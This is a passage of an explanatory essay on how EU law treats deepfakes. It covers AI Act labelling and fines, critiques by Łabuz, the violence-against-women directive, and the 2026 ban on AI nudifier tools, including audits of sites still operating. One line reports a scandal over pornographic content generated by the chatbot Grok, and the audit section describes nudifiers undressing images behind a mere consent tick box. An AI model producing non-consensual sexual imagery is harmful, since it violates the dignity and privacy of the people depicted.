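The marking makes this work easier for the largest platforms. Meta has signed the code as a provider and also owns platforms on which deepfakes spread. It has been working to identify and label AI-generated content there since February 2024, according to Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. A deployer may also use a platform's labelling tool to meet its own duty under the AI Act if the resulting label is clear enough. A label does not affect whether content is lawful, so if someone reports a fraudulent advertisement, the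 platform must assess it in the same way with or without one.

### Fines and who imposes them

When Łabuz complained in 2023 about the lack of sanctions, he noted that platforms already faced fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA. He wanted the AI Act to put similar pressure on the makers of deepfakes and the providers of AI systems. The final Act does so, but it is more lenient with small companies.

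For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. An advertising agency with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces at most €60,000. That is proportionate for an honest agency that forgets a label, but a weak deterrent to a small company set up to run fraudulent celebrity advertisements. The law against fraud also applies to such a company.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a generative system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Google do. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a politician would not have to wait for an authority to notice a fake. When setting a fine, the authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional and can treat commitments under the code as a mitigating factor.

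The labelling duty is four months old and the marking duty has only just reached older generators, so it is too early to judge whether the fines change how companies behave. Higher fines also do not help with Łabuz's broader complaint from 2023, that authorities often fail to enforce existing laws against malicious deepfakes, partly because they cannot identify the maker.

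## Sexual deepfakes and the choice of risk class

A sexual deepfake harms the person it shows even when viewers know it is fake, but the labelling rules are based on the idea that deepfakes do harm by deceiving their audience. Łabuz's main criticism of the Act is that it concentrates on political disinformation and neglects sexual deepfakes. In his summary for the University of Sydney, he points out that sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women and deepen gender-based discrimination.

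Suppose the owner of a paid website uses a commercial generator to make a sexual video of a former colleague. The generator's provider has built in the required marking, and the owner displays "made with AI" on screen throughout. Both have complied with Article 50, and no viewer thinks the video is real. But the woman never agreed to it, and everyone she used to work with can still watch it. The label helps her because she does not have to prove that she took no part, but she still has no control over how her image is used.

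The legislators had a partial excuse, because the AI Act regulates products on the internal market and a separate directive, adopted at about the same time, dealt with the criminal side of sexual deepfakes. That does not explain why the recitals do not mention the subject, an omission Łabuz also criticised.

### How common they are

In 2023 Łabuz wrote that, by some estimates, pornographic deepfakes might make up more than 90% of all deepfakes online. He took the number from another publication and did not explain what it measured. A share of videos could differ greatly from a share of images or views, and "pornographic" does not always mean non-consensual. His 2024 summary is more careful, since it refers only to video deepfakes and gives no percentage. The estimate is also at least three years old, so it is not a current figure.

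In more recent research, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) counted victims instead. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or candid pictures of women in public life. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 women and four men, or about one in six of the women and one in a hundred of the men.

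Some of the 50 members have only a weak connection to sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all of them women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifier (a tool that makes people in photographs look naked) next to the member's biography or portrait. The largest group, 37 members, appeared in search results for content that might no longer exist or never have existed. The groups overlap. The study cannot confirm the 90% estimate, because it counts politicians rather than deepfakes, but it supports Łabuz's point that women are the main targets.

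The ten leading nudifier sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Nudifiers are also easy to use. A user can sign up with an email address and get the first few pictures free, as Köver describes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026).

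### High risk or limited risk

In his 2023 paper, Łabuz reviewed the arguments for putting deepfakes in a stricter class. Mesarčík and colleagues, who had analysed the European Commission's proposal, wanted deepfakes classed as high-risk. They argued that deepfakes can directly violate fundamental rights and that the Commission had not explained its choice. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German parliament that represents the states, suggested in September 2021 that the EU consider high-risk status. It was concerned that deepfakes can covertly manipulate public debate, the same political focus that Łabuz later criticised in the Act.

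Two committees of the European Parliament came closer to his concern. Their draft report of April 2022 proposed a recital under which systems that generate deepfakes of existing people would be high-risk and also carry transparency duties. They mentioned harm to the people a deepfake misrepresents as well as the manipulation of viewers. Łabuz thought the Act should include a comment like this whichever risk class the legislators chose.

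The main argument against high-risk status is that the same software can dub a film or forge a confession. Łabuz quotes R. T. Toparlak, who wrote that some deepfakes would be high-risk "while others are completely harmless". He largely agrees, since he considers the technology neutral and thinks that in theory a deepfake's purpose and context should determine its class. But he accepts that no institution could check the purpose of every deepfake. He cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that people spread most deepfakes with malicious intent. That weakens the case against high-risk status, though such status would also burden the companies that supply film studios and advertisers.

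Łabuz's compromise was to reclassify or ban only "very concrete subgroups", and sexual deepfakes were among those he would ban. Since authorities cannot judge purposes one by one, this can only work for groups that legislators can describe in advance. Sexual deepfakes are the easiest to describe, because the definition only needs to cover what the picture shows and whether the person consented. A fake speech by a minister is harder to classify, since it could be propaganda, satire or a scene from a film.

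Łabuz doubted that reclassification alone would achieve much, writing that even strict obligations would not significantly change the trend in malicious deepfakes. His argument is persuasive when applied to determined forgers. High-risk requirements, such as risk management and technical documentation, mainly bind the companies that make the tools. They might make mainstream generators harder to abuse, but they would do little about a tool whose maker ignores the law.

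The Commission's 2021 proposal rated police deepfake detectors as riskier than deepfakes. The justification was that the private sector would mostly use the generators while the state would mostly use the detectors, and researchers at the European Parliament's research service argued that people need protection from state surveillance. Łabuz thought the need for countermeasures outweighed this concern.

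When Parliament took the detectors off the high-risk list, it kept an entry for AI systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence. Łabuz warned that this entry could indirectly bring detectors back into the high-risk class. Strict requirements seem reasonable for that use, because an innocent person could go to prison if a detector labels a genuine alibi video as fake.

### The directive on violence against women

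Łabuz saw a partial remedy in Directive (EU) 2024/1385, the *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence*. He wrote that it obliges member states to penalise "the creation and sharing" of sexual deepfakes. Article 5(1)(b) describes a single offence of producing or altering the material "and subsequently making accessible to the public", so the directive does not require member states to punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it. Łabuz's wording makes the directive sound stricter than it is, because it could be read as describing two offences. He probably shortened the condition, since he had quoted a similar one from the draft in 2023.

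The offence also requires that the conduct be likely to cause serious harm to the person shown. The material must potentially reach a number of people, so sending it to one friend may not be enough. Under Article 5(1)(b), the fake must make someone appear to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities". A typical nudifier picture, which shows a woman standing without clothes, does not clearly meet this condition. Point (a) mentions intimate parts, but a defence lawyer could argue that a body invented by software is not hers.

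The directive does cover threats to publish such material to coerce someone. The maximum penalty for these offences must be at least one year in prison. These are minimum rules, so member states may also punish creation alone. They have until 14 June 2027 to transpose the directive into national law, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. Denmark is not taking part. Victims in some countries may still lack this remedy more than two years after Łabuz pointed to it.

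### The ban of 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material, including audio, that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

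For both kinds of material, the rules are different for providers and deployers:

- A provider may not put a system on the EU market if generating such material is its intended purpose.
- A provider also may not offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material, without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer may not use any AI system for the purpose of generating such material. Accidental results do not count.

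The second rule addresses Łabuz's 2023 complaint that the Act focused on what systems were intended for and left some misuse unregulated. Providers don't market general image generators as tools for undressing people, but they must now expect some customers to try using them that way. The recitals suggest safeguards such as refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

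Unlike the labelling duty, the ban does not depend on whether anyone is deceived. It applies if the material credibly reproduces the person's face, voice or body, even if the scene is absurd. The website owner who labelled the video of a former colleague would therefore now be breaking the law. But the ban does not cover cartoons, or realistic pictures of a partly undressed person that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A fake photograph of a politician in underwear is still legal under Article 5, however degrading it is.

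The ban also leaves out people who use these tools privately, because the Act does not count them as deployers. Combined with the directive, this produces the following results:

| Conduct | Directive 2024/1385 | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a tool for undressing people without their consent | No specific offence | Prohibited |
| A business makes a sexual deepfake but does not publish it | No offence required | Prohibited |
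| A private person makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it | No offence required | Not prohibited for that person |
| A private person publishes a fake sex video of someone | Offence, if serious harm is likely | Not prohibited for that person |
| Someone threatens to publish such a video to coerce the victim | Offence | The threat itself is not covered |

A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and never shows it to anyone therefore breaks neither law, although national law may be stricter. The provider of the tool can still be liable. This division may be sensible, since a few companies are easier to supervise than millions of phones. But the ban covers only tools and professional use, so it does not make creating a sexual deepfake unlawful for everyone.

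The regulation gives the spread of nudification apps as the reason for the ban. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, calls the ban a direct response to the scandal over pornographic content generated by the chatbot Grok. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said in Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law". Parliament had backed a ban by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*.

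The amendment meets much of what Łabuz asked for. It introduces the ban, and Recital 11 of the amending regulation addresses the silence he had criticised, describing non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, "in particular" against women. The legislators did not act on the other part of his compromise, and no other subgroup of deepfakes has moved into the high-risk class. Łabuz does not appear to have commented publicly on the ban.

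### The first days of enforcement

Łabuz warned in 2023 that even outright bans would not be completely effective. On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. Benjamin Shultz, lead author of the study of members of the European Parliament, also worked on the audit.

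The two researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten most popular sites. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* article. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. For tools made for this purpose, the recitals call for reliable proof that the person in the picture has consented.

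The woman in the test picture did not exist, so the results were not themselves prohibited material. But a site that relies on a tick box seems unlikely to protect a real woman. The timing is a better reason for caution, because sites still being online on the ban's first day does not mean it has failed. NewsIreland.EU reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The European Commission has also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label.

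The question of who will impose these fines is more worrying. As with the marking duty, the AI Office supervises companies that build on their own models. The Commission is also responsible for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so Brussels would handle a case like Grok. National authorities are responsible for most other nudifiers, but many still lacked the necessary legal powers in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained on the day the ban began that the country had not yet named a competent authority.

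This division is a problem because, as Shultz and colleagues found, most of the harm occurs on small sites that are often based offshore. They want the ban to cover gateway sites, and due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. Those companies are often easier to reach than the sites, and a nudifier that cannot take payments will struggle to stay in business. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove sexual deepfakes, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.
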